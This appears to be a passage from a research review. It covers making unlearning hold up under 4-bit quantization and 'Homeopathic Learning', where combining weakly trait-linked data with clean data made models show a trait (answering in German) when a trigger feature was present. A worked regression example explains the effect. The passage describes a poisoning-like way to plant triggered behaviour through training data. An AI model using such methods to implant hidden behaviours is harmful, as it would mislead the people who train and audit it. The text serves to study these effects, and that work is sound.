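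Wang and colleagues flatten the forget loss against rounding by rounding the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that training accounts for the rounding error. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With NPO and retain training, this cut the 4-bit model's score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles from 51.4 to 34.3. A quantized model retrained without the articles scored 36.0 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the defended model knew about as little of them. But its score for retained knowledge was 37.2, compared with 46.5 for the retrained model.

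### Training data with non-additive effects

Effects can also fail to add up within a single training run. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on data associated with an unwanted trait, which had little effect alone. When they added clean, contrasting data, the models learned to show the trait when a feature found only in the first dataset was present. In one test with a harmless trait, answering in German, the rate with that feature present rose from 0% to 72%. Training for the same number of steps without the clean data had no such effect.

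Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model that is linear in its weights. A simple version has two input features and one training example, (3, 1), with a target of 1. Gradient descent from zero gives the weights (0.3, 0.1), so the larger feature gets most of the weight and the model predicts only 0.1 for the input (0, 1). Training only on a clean example, (3, 0) with a target of 0, leaves the weights at zero because the prediction is already 0. Training on both examples gives the weights (0, 1), and the prediction for (0, 1) rises to 1.

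A first-order forecast would miss the combined effect completely, because the clean example has zero gradient at the start. The clean example affects the weights only after the other example has moved them, through the same kind of Hessian term that makes the order of two steps matter. Training the tangent model on both datasets together would predict the combined effect, but testing each dataset separately would not reveal it.

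The regression model leaves out the optimizer, which affected the results. In the German test, the trait never appeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. They tested two small language models and an image classifier on data they constructed, so how often this happens in ordinary training data is unknown.
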